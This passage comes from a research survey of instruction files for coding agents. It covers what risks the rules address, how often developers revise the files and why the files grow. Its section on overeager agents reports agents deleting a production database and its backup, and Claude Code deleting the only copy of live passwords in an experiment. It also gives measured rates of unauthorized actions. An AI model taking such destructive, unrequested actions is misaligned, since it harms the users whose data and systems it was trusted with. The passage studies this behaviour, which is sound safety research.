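Sun and colleagues' examples are nearly all about writing secure code. One file requires Laravel's prepared statements "to prevent SQL injection", an attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form. Other examples are instructions to validate all input or to check a user's permissions before an operation, and some are only general reminders to follow security best practices. An agent could follow all these rules and still delete the developer's database while testing the code.

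Limits on the agent are more likely to fall under another of their categories, exclusion behaviors, which they describe as common. But that category covers forbidden actions of every kind, and their example is "DO NOT write complicated and confusing code". In one of the `.mdc` files, a developer forbids an action that would only be a nuisance, telling the agent to avoid "at all costs" starting another live server because one is already running.

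The 4.4% for the Cursor files is hard to compare with Yan's data, in which 870 of 4,661 segments (19%) were security rules. Yan's segments all contain rule words, so they exclude most of the descriptions and plain instructions that lower the share in the Cursor files. Yan also counts restrictions on the agent's actions, while most of the security content in Sun and colleagues' study concerns the product.

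Rule files can also create risks. About 1.5% of the passages coded in the study contained something like a private link, a path on the developer's computer or a setting that might be a secret. One file documents a key for signing login tokens that "Defaults to 'banana' if not provided", which anyone can read if the repository is public.

### Permissions and version control in the census

Zarzycki's census is much larger, but its published categories are mostly too broad to show which actions developers restrict. For example, 79.3% of repositories have at least one rule about the agent's own behavior, which could be a ban on deleting files or a request to keep answers short.

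Zarzycki counted rules on permissions (what the agent may do) and escalation (when it should turn to a person), but only to check for a link with AI-marked commits, and found no clear link. The paper doesn't give the share of repositories that have these rules.

Version control has the same problem, because many of the rules in that category are about commit message format. The published tables have no separate entry for a *force-push*, which replaces the history on the server with the agent's own version and can erase other people's commits.

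The appendix does contain a few narrower counts, all from Haiku's uncorrected labels:

- **Opening pull requests:** Of the 1,345 files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 3.5% (about 47) prohibit something about how agents create pull requests or whether they may, while 8.5% (about 114) require something.
- **Posting reviews:** Of the 401 files with rules on code review, 3.2% (about 13) prohibit something to do with the agent's permissions, its posting of comments or the disclosure of AI use.
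- **Leaking through commit messages:** Of the 1,739 files with rules on commit messages, 2.1% (about 37) forbid non-public content or notes about the working process.

These are lower limits, because Zarzycki looked for such details only in rules on four collaboration subjects. A file that bans pull requests in a general list of forbidden actions might not appear in the first count. The released data include annotations for every statement and identify each file's version, so other researchers could count rules on force-pushing or permissions.

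### Actions with and without a count

The table lists the closest published figure for some actions that could do serious harm. In the rows on deployment and packages, "files" means the 332 files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read.

| Action | Nearest published count | What nobody has counted |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing secrets or personal data | 194 of Yan's 870 security rules | Rules about the agent's own actions, apart from those about the code it writes |
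| Deleting data | 248 of the 870, for all destructive commands | Rules specifically about deletion |
| Force-pushing | 58.0% of census repositories have a rule on version control or collaboration | Rules on force-pushing |
| Deploying | 18.4% of files cover deployment or operation | Rules that restrict deployment |
| Contacting outsiders | About 47 census files with a prohibition on creating pull requests, and about 13 on posting reviews or related matters | Rules on email, chat messages or issues in other projects |
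| Installing packages | 38.9% of files cover configuration and the environment | Rules that restrict installation |
| Editing the instruction file | 44.3% of census repositories have a rule on instruction files | Rules that forbid the agent to edit them |
| Spending money | None | Any rule on spending |

A broad category gives at best a rough upper limit on how many repositories have a specific rule. If every rule on force-pushing counts as version control, at most 58.0% of census repositories have one, but the real figure could be 5% or 40%.

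Several of the middle-column figures include instructions to take the risky action. Many files that cover the environment tell the agent to install packages, because the project won't run without them. Some projects, such as Zoonk, also ask agents to update the instruction file. An agent that rewrites its own rules could remove an inconvenient one, but nobody has published figures on how many projects guard against that.

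Of the risky actions, spending gets the least coverage. None of the content categories in these studies is about cost, although an agent with access to a cloud account could rent an expensive server, and one with the key to a paid service could run up a bill overnight. Rules about spending may appear under other headings, such as deployment, or may be too rare to have needed their own category. Many open-source projects also have nothing for an agent to spend.

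### Why a rule may be missing

Suppose the tide-table project's AGENTS.md has no rule about force-pushing. There could be several reasons:

- GitHub already rejects force-pushes to the project's main branch, or the agent's settings block the command.
- The rule is in a maintainer's personal file or an organization-wide one.
- The agent has no password or key that would let it push at all.
- The maintainers thought it too obvious to write down.
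- An `/init` command drafted the file, and nobody noticed the gap.
- Nobody considered the possibility.

The first three reasons could make the project safer than its file suggests, and the last two could leave it exposed. The file alone doesn't show which reason applies. Yan similarly notes that written rules may have other protections behind them, such as automated checks or company tools, which a study of CLAUDE.md files can't detect.

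A researcher could rule out some of these explanations by checking the settings files that a project keeps in its repository. Personal settings and access keys aren't public, so the researcher would have to ask the developers about those. None of these studies asked developers why they had left out a particular rule.

Developers' habits suggest that many omissions are unplanned. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, almost half of the respondents said they add a rule only when the AI makes a mistake. That works well for frequent, minor mistakes, such as the wrong kind of quotation mark, but when a mistake is rare and serious, developers write the rule only after the damage is done. A project could therefore have many rules about formatting and none about the production database.

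In 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 a Cursor agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS and the database's backup. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *Overeager Coding Agents* as examples of agents doing more than the user asked.

Research on technical controls offers little help with forgotten rules. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on topics such as sandboxes and access control. The enforcement mechanisms in these papers carry out a policy that somebody has already written, and none deals with mistakes in writing it. If nobody thinks of a deny rule, it will be missing from the settings as well as from AGENTS.md.

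### What agents do when nobody states the limits

If a developer leaves out a rule because it seems obvious, the agent has to work it out. In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, removing one sentence about scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Yan mentions this result, citing Rashidi's review.

Researchers gave coding agents harmless requests in situations where a careless action could do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the passwords for the live system. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five.

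Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if the user hasn't authorized it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as a folder of access keys. They logged the agents' commands and file edits, compared the files before and after, and used fixed tests to check whether the agent had triggered any traps. They counted a run as overeager if the agent triggered at least one.

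For the comparison, the researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one had a "Scope of consent" block spelling out what the user had authorized. They varied the request itself and didn't test a sentence in an instruction file.

All three models took more unauthorized actions without it:

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the block | Overeager runs without it |
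|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

The well-known figures therefore come from GLM-4.6 running in Claude Code, not from one of Anthropic's own models. They are unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions gave different results in 13 scenarios, and in all 13 the version without the block was the overeager one. If the block made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the overeager one in each scenario, and the probability of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>13</sup>, or about 0.0002.

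The size of the effect is less certain. Qu and colleagues designed these scenarios by hand for the comparison and describe the result as an upper limit. When they also randomly varied the prompt style, the clutter in the folder and other details, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results on the 76 scenarios also varied with the random seed. For MiniMax-M2.7 without the block, the rate was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another.

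The experiment is also weak evidence of how well a line in AGENTS.md would work. Each block described the limits of one task and came with the request, whereas a rule in an instruction file covers every task, and the model may have read thousands of words since reading it. The experiment does show that leaving out a limit can matter, and that seeming obvious is a weak reason to omit a rule about passwords or backups.

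How much it matters depends on the agent. In a larger test with 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues ran the same model in four agent programs. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code was overeager in 27.7% of runs, Gemini CLI in 10.4%, Codex in 5.4% and OpenHands in 1.1%. They attribute OpenHands' low rate to the fact that it asks before continuing. Each program completed between 70% and 75% of its tasks on average, so asking first doesn't seem to have reduced completion much, though the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

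These rates are approximate. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic tests were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The agents also ran with their permission checks turned off, so for a developer who keeps those checks on, Claude Code might ask before making a deletion that it made without asking in the experiment.

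## How often are the files revised, and what do the revisions change?

Developers return to most instruction files at least once, usually to add something. Estimates of how many files they revise range from about a third to four fifths:

| Study | What the researchers looked at | Share changed after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | Instruction sets of popular, active projects, October 2026 | 81.8% |
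| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Root files of projects that use agents, 2025 | 67.0% (Claude Code), 59.8% (Copilot), 59.4% (Codex) |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files, 2025 | 50% |
| Cai and colleagues | 325 rule files for AI editors, October 2025 | 36% |

The age of the files probably explains much of this range. The two lowest figures come from 2025, when AGENTS.md had just become a common format and many of the AI-editor projects were a few months old. If developers made a first edit to a hypothetical 20% of the still-unedited files each month, they would have edited 49% of the files after three months and 83% after eight. The same habits could therefore produce both 50% and 81.8%. None of these studies compares its files with files of the same age from another collection.

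The projects also differ. Every repository in the census had changed in the previous 90 days, and active projects have more occasions to update their instructions. An instruction set can also include two files, giving developers two places to edit. Counting files separately, Zarzycki found later commits for 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files. The CLAUDE.md figure may be lower partly because some of those files only point to AGENTS.md, and a one-line pointer rarely needs changing.

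The revision rate in Cai and colleagues' study also depends on whether one counts files or projects. Developers had changed 117 of the 325 rule files (36%), but those files belonged to 55 of the 83 projects (66%). Many projects apparently revise some of their rule files and leave the others unchanged.

The most recent estimate is harder to interpret. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.4% of the files it analyzed had only one recorded modification. If that modification is usually the file's creation, developers had revised about 60% of the files, much as in the 2025 data. But these records come from pull requests, so they would not include edits that developers committed directly.

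These figures don't measure how carefully developers maintain the files, because fixing a typo counts as an edit and a short file with stable build commands may not need editing.

### Revisions per file

Context files in GHAgentFiles, the dataset from Cardoen and colleagues, have an average of 3.3 revisions each, or 2.8 if skill and subagent files are included. The 3.3 includes each file's creation and, for some files, its deletion. About 13,700 of the 72,100 context files no longer existed in the latest version of their repositories. This leaves roughly two ordinary edits per context file.

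Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found more activity a year earlier. Their 10,659 commits average 4.6 per file, with 6.1 for Claude Code, 4.0 for Codex and 3.3 for Copilot. They looked only at root files, while GHAgentFiles also includes nested files and Cursor rules, which developers may revise less often. The counting method also matters, because Cardoen and colleagues followed only the main line of each repository's history. Five edits to a file on a separate branch that was then merged would usually count as one revision.

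Edits are spread unevenly across files, which averages don't show. Of the 155 AGENTS.md files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined, 77 had never changed, 36 had changed once and 32 had changed between two and seven times. The other ten had at least ten commits each and accounted for 37% of all commits.

### How long developers wait between edits

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that the median time between consecutive commits to a file was 23.8 hours for Claude Code, 22.3 hours for Codex and 68.0 hours for Copilot.

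A file with fifty commits has 49 gaps between them, while a file with a single commit has none, so frequently edited files count more toward the median. The median therefore doesn't show that developers edit a typical CLAUDE.md every day. In the study by Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, for example, developers of the web framework Neo.mjs changed its AGENTS.md 49 times in 19 days, about once every nine or ten hours, while those of another framework, Fiber, made 11 changes in 148 days, about one every two weeks. If we pool the gaps from both projects, more than four fifths come from Neo.mjs, and so does the median.

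The medians are therefore better evidence of how edits cluster than of how often a project edits its file. Developers often edit the instructions again within a day or so, and may then leave them unchanged for months.

### What the edits change

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 commits, leaving out those that created a file. Two people labelled each commit, and a third resolved the 34 on which they disagreed. Some 33 commits received more than one label. Developers added instructions in 66 of the commits and changed existing ones in 32. Deletions accounted for 19 labels, 15 for lines and four for whole sections. Only eight commits consisted entirely of maintenance that left the instructions unchanged, such as reformatting.

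The paper includes a real edit of each main kind:

| Kind | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Addition | Added "Run tests before committing" and a similar line under a heading that starts with "CRITICAL" |
| Correction | Changed the command `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup` |
| Deletion | Removed instructions for reflowing paragraphs to "a hard 80 character limit" |

This small correction matters because the package manager pnpm has a built-in `setup` command, which an agent following the old line would have run instead of the project's script.

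Mohsenimofidi and colleagues had earlier sorted the 169 commits to their ten busiest files. Although they used different categories, most of the shares are close:

| Kind of edit | 100 sampled commits (Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues) | 169 commits to ten files (Mohsenimofidi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Add lines | 48% | 46% |
| Add a section | 30% | 15% |
| Change existing instructions | 32% | 35% |
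| Remove lines | 15% | 14% |
| Remove a section | 4% | 1% |

Both samples give extra weight to files that developers edit often, and Neo.mjs alone could account for more than a quarter of the 169 commits. Still, changing an existing instruction is clearly common. The earlier study's table shows such changes in 59 of the 169 commits, although Cardoen and colleagues describe them as rare when they summarize that study. Additions exceed deletions, which suggests that the files tend to get longer.

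Cai and colleagues examined 1,540 rules that developers had added, modified or deleted, after excluding 354 trivial edits such as changes to punctuation. Developers most often revised rules about business logic, with 39 changes per 100 rules, and directory structure, with 37. Both subjects depend on details of the project that change as it grows.

Security rules had only seven changes per 100 rules, and most of those changes were deletions. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers give up on such rules because models handle vague demands for security badly. Their numbers work out to about 13 deletions among 21 changes, which is weak evidence for that explanation because a single cleanup in one project could produce most of the deletions.

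### Does the timing look like prompt debugging?

*Prompt debugging* means rewriting an instruction, seeing what the agent does, and rewriting it again until it works. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues argue that the edits they studied don't fit this pattern. They reason that prompt debugging would produce many commits within a single session, and that corrections would follow the previous commit especially quickly.

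In the hand-coded sample, the median gap before a correction was 54.5 hours, compared with 36.7 hours for all 100 commits. Deletions were the quickest edits, with a median of 16.6 hours for lines and 0.8 hours for sections. The researchers interpret these deletions as tidying up, and conclude that developers mostly revise instructions as new requirements and conventions come up.

This is decent evidence that developers don't usually commit every attempt. It's much weaker evidence that they aren't debugging, for several reasons:

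- **Commits leave out failed attempts.** A developer can try five wordings in an afternoon and commit only the one that worked. If they do commit all five in a pull request, GitHub can combine them into one commit when somebody merges it.
- **The difference is small.** Developers made 12 of the 32 corrections within 24 hours of the previous commit (38%), compared with 30 of the other 68 commits (44%). With only 32 corrections, chance alone could move their share by about 17 percentage points in either direction.
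- **The previous commit may be unrelated.** The researchers measured the time since the last change to any context file in the repository. A developer might correct a testing rule 54 hours after somebody else added a paragraph on architecture.
- **Additions can be debugging too.** If an agent deploys unfinished tide tables and a developer responds by adding "Never run `make deploy`", this counts as an addition, although its purpose is to correct the agent.

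About half of the gaps between revisions are shorter than a day. Even the longer gaps could fit slow debugging, where a developer writes a rule on Monday, sees the agent misread it on Wednesday and rewrites it. To distinguish this from a revision that adds a new requirement, we need to know why the developer made the change.

### Why developers say they change the rules

Cai and colleagues studied the reasons in two ways, and the results look contradictory. In their survey, 77.8% of the 99 practitioners chose correcting the AI's errors as a main trigger for modifying their rule files, and 63.6% chose refining the wording. In the repositories, corrections were among the rarest reasons:

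| Reason | What it covers | Share of changes with a known reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Extending the rules to new parts of the project or new editor features | 29.2% |
| Context enrichment | Adding background knowledge that the model lacks | 26.6% |
| Synchronization | Keeping the rules in step with the code | 18.5% |
| Refinement | Making the wording clearer or narrower | 17.7% |
| Correction | Responding to errors or unwanted behavior | 6.3% |
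| Pruning | Removing obsolete or redundant rules | 1.8% |

These percentages cover 504 of the 1,540 changes. For the other 1,036, at least one of three language models labeled the commit message and the other changed files as insufficient evidence of the reason for the change.

Cai and colleagues attribute the contrast to negativity bias. In their account, developers remember fixing an agent's mistake better than adding a routine paragraph about a new module because the mistake was frustrating. That's plausible, but they didn't test it, and other explanations don't assume that developers misremember.

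The survey measures the share of developers who report a kind of change, while the commit data measure the share of changes of that kind. Suppose ten developers each change their rules 20 times, and each makes one of those changes to correct an error by the AI. All ten could reasonably choose correction in a survey that allows several answers, but corrections would make up only 5% of the changes.

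The filter for known reasons also keeps some kinds of change more often than others. When a developer adds a rule about the `extractors/` directory in the same commit as files in that directory, the reason is easy to infer. The commit gives no clue to the reason if the developer was reacting to an agent's misbehavior in a chat and wrote only "update rules" as the message. Deletions made up 296 of the 1,540 changes but only 26 of the 504 with a known reason, so the filter removed 91% of them, compared with 62% of the other changes.

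We don't know how many corrections it removed. Corrections could make up anywhere from 2% of all changes, if none of the 1,036 unexplained changes were corrections, to 69%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to show that the developers in the survey were wrong about their own habits.

The survey and the commits also cover different groups of developers, and the respondents may have been thinking of private code at work. Cai and colleagues looked only at each project's main branch, so they missed rules that developers tried on another branch and dropped before merging.

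### Do developers correct errors by adding prohibitions?

In the same paper's commit data, 22 of the 32 corrections (69%) added a rule, seven modified one and three deleted one. The abstract says that the surveyed developers typically correct errors by adding new prohibitions, but this claim comes from the commit data, and the survey didn't ask about it.

Even there, the evidence for prohibitions is partly circular. Cai and colleagues classified a change as a correction if it introduced a negative constraint such as "Do NOT" or if its commit message mentioned a fix. A new prohibition could therefore count as a correction without any sign that an agent had made a mistake. The data, which include only 32 cases, do suggest that developers respond to a problem more often by adding a rule than by editing an existing one.

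Individual commits sometimes make it clearer why a file was revised. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues describe a commit in the database project RDF4J in which a developer fixed an unreliable test and changed AGENTS.md to explain how to handle such tests. In the logging program rsyslog, a developer removed the instruction to run a script and wrote in the commit message that the agent "shall no longer call stylecheck.sh", but didn't explain why.

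Voria, Cannavale and colleagues published a plan for a larger study, *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, in June 2026, before they had results. They plan to sort more than 10,000 commits by type of maintenance, such as correcting a fault or adapting to a change, and to compare when each type occurs. They will use the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected in 2025, and the study will still cover only changes that developers committed.

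### Lines that nobody updates

A file can have many revisions and still contain outdated instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but also describes the code at the time of writing. If the project later switches to a logging library, the description becomes false, but the agent still reads an instruction to use `print()`.

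Projects with several instruction files have to update the same rule in more than one place. In the location-tracking app Dawarich, AGENTS.md specified Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md required Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from files in different formats and found differing guidance in 16.1% of them. Some of these differences may be deliberate, and the rest may have causes other than missed updates.

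The revision rates don't measure whether a project's files give the same instructions. If Dawarich's developers added a paragraph to both files every week but never changed the lines on formatting, both files would count as revised, but the two agents would still receive different formatting instructions.

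## How long do the files get, and why do they keep growing?

The median instruction set in Zarzycki's census has 818 words, or less than two printed pages. One set in ten has fewer than 163 words, and one in ten has more than 3,010. The files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected in 2025 were shorter, with medians of 535 words for Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 335.5 for Codex.

The two studies cover different projects, and some instruction sets in the census combine two files, so the difference doesn't show how much files grew in a year.

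File length differs only modestly between tools. A randomly chosen Copilot file is longer than a randomly chosen Codex file about 60% of the time. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues checked whether Codex's files are shorter because it gets easier tasks. They found that its code was slightly more complex than other agents' code, though there was less of it, so they attribute the shorter files to each tool's conventions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt behind Codex's `/init` command asks for a concise document. That may partly explain the shorter files.

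Most files have one main heading, six or seven second-level headings for the major topics, and shorter subsections below those. Only nine of the 2,303 files go as deep as a fifth level. Lengths vary a lot. The file for a Python bioinformatics library has 21 lines in three sections, while the file for a project that builds agent tools has 329 lines in 74 sections.

### What reading scores measure

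Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also describe the files as difficult to read. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means easier text. The medians were 42.4 for Claude Code, 44.4 for Copilot and 51.4 for Codex, and the usual scale calls anything from 30 to 50 "difficult". But the formula takes no account of meaning, as three short instructions show:

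| Instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Do it the way we do it. | 115 |
| Never run `make deploy`. | 76 |
| Use dependency injection. | −22 |

The first line scores as easier than a picture book on this scale, but an agent couldn't act on it. The third scores as harder than a legal document, though many programmers would understand it at once (dependency injection means giving a component the other parts it needs instead of having it create them).

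The researchers found the same problem in real files. One of them rated 100 files as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, and the ratings barely matched the scores (rank correlation 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). Files that scored as easy were mostly flat lists of short commands. Files that scored as hard had long sentences about the system's architecture, full of acronyms and technical terms, but often described the project most completely. The score is also meant for human readers, so it's even less clear what it means for a language model.

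### Advice on length

As of July 2026, Anthropic advises developers to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, because longer files use more of the context window and make the model less likely to follow them. Cursor recommends keeping each rule file under 500 lines, according to a reply in *PSA*, a thread on its forum. There is no fixed limit on the number of files, and the user who started the thread had tried 50 without much trouble.

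The developers of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, publish their rules in several lengths and keep a list of how much text each tool accepts. In January 2026, the list gave a guideline of about two pages for Copilot. Some tools enforce a limit, such as 12,000 characters for Google's Antigravity and 1,000 for the instructions field in the code-review service CodeRabbit.

The census is hard to compare with advice given in lines. The sample file from the tide-table project has 35 words on ten lines, including blank ones. At that density, 200 lines would hold 700 words, and more than half of the instruction sets in the census would exceed the length Anthropic advises. A file with long paragraphs could fit several times as many words into the same number of lines.

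Vendors and bloggers also had little evidence for such numbers when they began to recommend them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) mentions advice to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines and notes that nobody had validated it with a controlled comparison.

### Configuration smells

Programmers use the word *smell* for a pattern that often accompanies a problem but isn't necessarily an error. Dos Santos and colleagues drew up a list of six for instruction files by reading 14 articles from the first three pages of a Google search. They then looked for the smells in 100 files from popular projects, collected in January 2026. A Gemini model searched for four of them, and one researcher checked each case it reported:

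| Smell | What it means | Files flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that an automatic checker (a linter) could enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | Not applicable |
| Skill leakage | Detailed instructions for a rare task | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | A generated file that nobody revised | 24 | Not applicable |
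| Blind reference | A pointer to a document without an explanation of its purpose | 16 | 14 |

The abstract's figures of 62% for lint leakage and 35% for skill leakage are from before the check. Nobody reviewed the files where the model found no leakage, so it could also have missed cases.

In a typical conflict, one part of the file for Inkline, a component library, required new components to go into `packages/ui/components`, while another part required `packages/components`. An example of skill leakage is the section in the file for quickemu, a virtual machine tool, on how to add support for another operating system. The section takes up space in every session, though most sessions don't involve that task.

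The tests can't fully support some of the labels. A file counted as init fossilization if it had only one commit, so a short handwritten file that never needed a change would count too. For lint leakage, the model was given only the instruction file and couldn't check whether the project had a linter that enforced the rules. If it didn't, the line on indentation was the agent's only guidance on how to indent.

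Most of the 42 long files don't contradict themselves, but 13 of the 16 files with a confirmed conflict are long. This is partly because a file with more instructions has more pairs that could contradict each other. Ten instructions form 45 pairs, and forty form 780.

Dos Santos and colleagues name skill leakage as one cause of overly long files, but their data don't support this. Their figures on which smells occur together imply that 12 of the 29 files with skill leakage (41%) were long, about the same as the share of all files (42%).

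Some maintainers do cut their files. One project's maintainers shortened its AGENTS.md from 598 lines to 149 because they thought current models do better with 150 to 200. Google's adk-python moved its Python style guide out of AGENTS.md into a skill file, which an agent loads only when needed.

### Growth over a file's history

Cuts like these are less common than additions. In the 2025 data, the median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median number deleted was below 15 for every tool. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks how long individual instructions last. It covers 247,694 instruction lifetimes in 1,867 repositories from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' list.

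The method splits each version of a file into single instructions, ignoring headings, tables and code, and matches them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. An instruction counts as removed if it has no match in the next version, and as new if it has none in the previous version. In a test on 50 hand-checked pairs of versions, every match the method made was correct, and it found 93% of the true matches.

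The median file ends with about 1.2 times as many instructions as it had at the start. The average increase is much larger, at 226%, because some files grow far more than the rest. About 64% of repositories with several versions of a file gained instructions, and 27% lost some.

At the end of its recorded history, the median file has 39 instructions, and one in ten has more than 131.

When instructions disappear, they mostly disappear together:

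| How the instruction disappeared | Instructions | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| In a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 67.2% |
| By separate deletion | 40,355 | 32.2% |
| By moving to a neighboring file | 682 | 0.5% |

A *wholesale rewrite* is a commit that removes at least 75% of a file's instructions, provided there were at least five. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Nearly a third of rewrites left the file with no instructions. The category would include projects that abandoned their instruction file or moved the text somewhere the study didn't look, as well as projects that carefully condensed their rules.

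Chakrabarti argues that developers rewrite the files because they have grown. The evidence is that 5% of the commit messages for rewrites mention that the file was too long or needed trimming, and none mention that it had stopped working. The other 95% mention neither, so we don't know why most of the rewrites happened.

Growth then resumes. Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite. Scaled to a file with 100 instructions just before the rewrite, the medians look like this:

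| Point in the file's history | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Ten commits before | 79 |
| Just before the rewrite | 100 |
| Just after | 27 |
| Ten commits after | 39 |

Chakrabarti describes growth as faster after a rewrite, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before, but the later percentage is of a much smaller file. In this example, the file gained 21 instructions in the ten commits before the rewrite and 12 in the ten after it.

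### A model of forgotten reasons

Chakrabarti says the files grow because maintainers forget why they wrote a rule. They can easily add a rule, but to delete one safely they need to know what would go wrong without it.

Trial and error is a poor substitute because rules can overlap. Suppose the tide-table project's file has both "Never run `make deploy`" and "Deployment is for maintainers". The agent behaves the same if only one of these lines is missing, so testing one line at a time would make both look unnecessary. To find the smallest set of rules that still works, a maintainer might have to test every possible combination, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations.

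Pruning is easier than that. A maintainer can test the rules one at a time, removing each unnecessary rule before testing the next. After removing the first deployment rule, they would find that the second has become necessary. This takes 39 rounds of testing, and the resulting file may not be the shortest possible, but it keeps everything essential. The main obstacle is that each round requires many tasks, because agents behave inconsistently and some rules matter only once a year.

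The model turns forgetting into a prediction about file size:

1. Let *a* be the age of an instruction, counted in commits to the file since somebody added it.
2. The chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason for it is e<sup>−ba</sup>. The larger *b* is, the faster people forget.
3. The chance that the instruction is unnecessary at that age is s(a).
4. A maintainer deletes an instruction only if both are true, so the chance that a given commit deletes it is h(a) ≈ e<sup>−ba</sup> · s(a).
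5. To reach age *a*, an instruction has to survive every commit along the way. The chance of that is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)).
6. Because h(a) shrinks by a constant factor with each commit, all the deletion chances together add up to a finite number, however old the instruction gets. The survival chance therefore stops falling at some level *S* above zero, and that share of instructions is never deleted.
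7. If developers add *A* instructions per commit, then after *t* commits the file has about A · S · t of them.

Fitting the model to the repositories gives *b* = 0.222, so the chance of recovering a reason halves every 3.1 commits. With s(a) treated as constant, the estimate for it is 0.072. Together these values produce the following pattern:

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion in that commit | Share of instructions still there |
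|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 75% |

The last column levels off at 74.5%, which is *S*. If developers add two instructions per commit, after 50 commits the file has 2 × 0.745 × 50, or about 75 instructions. (The exact sum is closer to 77, because some of the newest instructions will be deleted later but are still in the file.) After 200 commits it would have about 300.

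In Chakrabarti's model, the file keeps growing because instructions become very unlikely to be deleted as they age. If every instruction instead had a 3% chance of deletion in each commit, whatever its age, the file would level off at about 67 instructions (2 / 0.03), where deletions would match the two additions per commit.

The model covers only separate deletions, not wholesale rewrites, which will remove many of the 74.5%. Few files reach 50 commits, so the prediction of unlimited growth is extrapolated from the files with the most commits and holds only if nobody rewrites them.

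### Other explanations for the growth

Chakrabarti tested several alternatives, each of which predicts a different pattern of deletions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions become outdated, or the project moves on | Older instructions are more likely to go | They are less likely to go |
| Fragile instructions go early, and sturdier ones remain | Deletions slow down along a particular curve | The curve fits badly in the main analysis |
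| Maintainers have a fixed amount of time for a growing file | The number of deletions stays the same | It rises by about two thirds when the file doubles in size |

The first finding shows only that developers become less likely to remove instructions, not that the instructions stay up to date. An outdated rule that nobody notices would also stay in the file.

Limited time seems to explain part of the slowdown, since deletions grow slightly more slowly than the file. But older instructions were less likely to be deleted even after Chakrabarti accounted for file size.

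The fragile-instruction explanation is harder to rule out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average, forgetting scored 0.815 and fragility scored −0.482. With another way of combining the repositories, the scores were 0.658 and 0.543, so much of the gap depends on the statistical method.

The same curve can also arise without any forgetting. Suppose that 25.5% of instructions are temporary, each with a 22% chance of deletion in each commit, and the rest are permanent. After 1, 3, 10 and 20 commits, the shares still in the file would be 94%, 87%, 77% and 75%, the same as in the table for the forgetting model. Chakrabarti didn't test this version. The files would grow just as fast, but the permanent rules could all be useful, with no surplus to clear out.

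The commits can be used to measure only h(a), the product of two chances, and not each chance separately. Deletions become rarer as rules age if maintainers forget the reasons for the rules, but also if they delete the bad rules first and most of the remaining ones are necessary.

Other evidence points more directly to memory. Developers delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, perhaps because they remember why they wrote them, though they may also be reluctant to remove a colleague's rule. When a new instruction repeats one that the file used to have, a wholesale rewrite had removed the original 60% of the time. Some rewrites apparently remove rules that the project still needs.

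### Writing the reasons down

If files grow because people forget the reasons for their instructions, recording those reasons should stop the growth. Chakrabarti tested this with *prompt comments*, notes that the file's maintainers can read but the agent can't. Claude Code already strips comment blocks from CLAUDE.md, so they work in much the same way.

The main experiment used writing tasks rather than programming tasks. Chakrabarti took them from IFEval, a benchmark with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Each task had two or three of these requirements, hidden from the models. One copy of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model wrote the responses, and another maintained the instructions for it. After each round, the maintainer received a vague complaint, such as "the response's punctuation breaks a rule", and could add or delete instructions. The maintainer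 had no memory of earlier rounds, so the comments were its only record of why an instruction was there.

These are the results for 184 tasks after 51 rounds:

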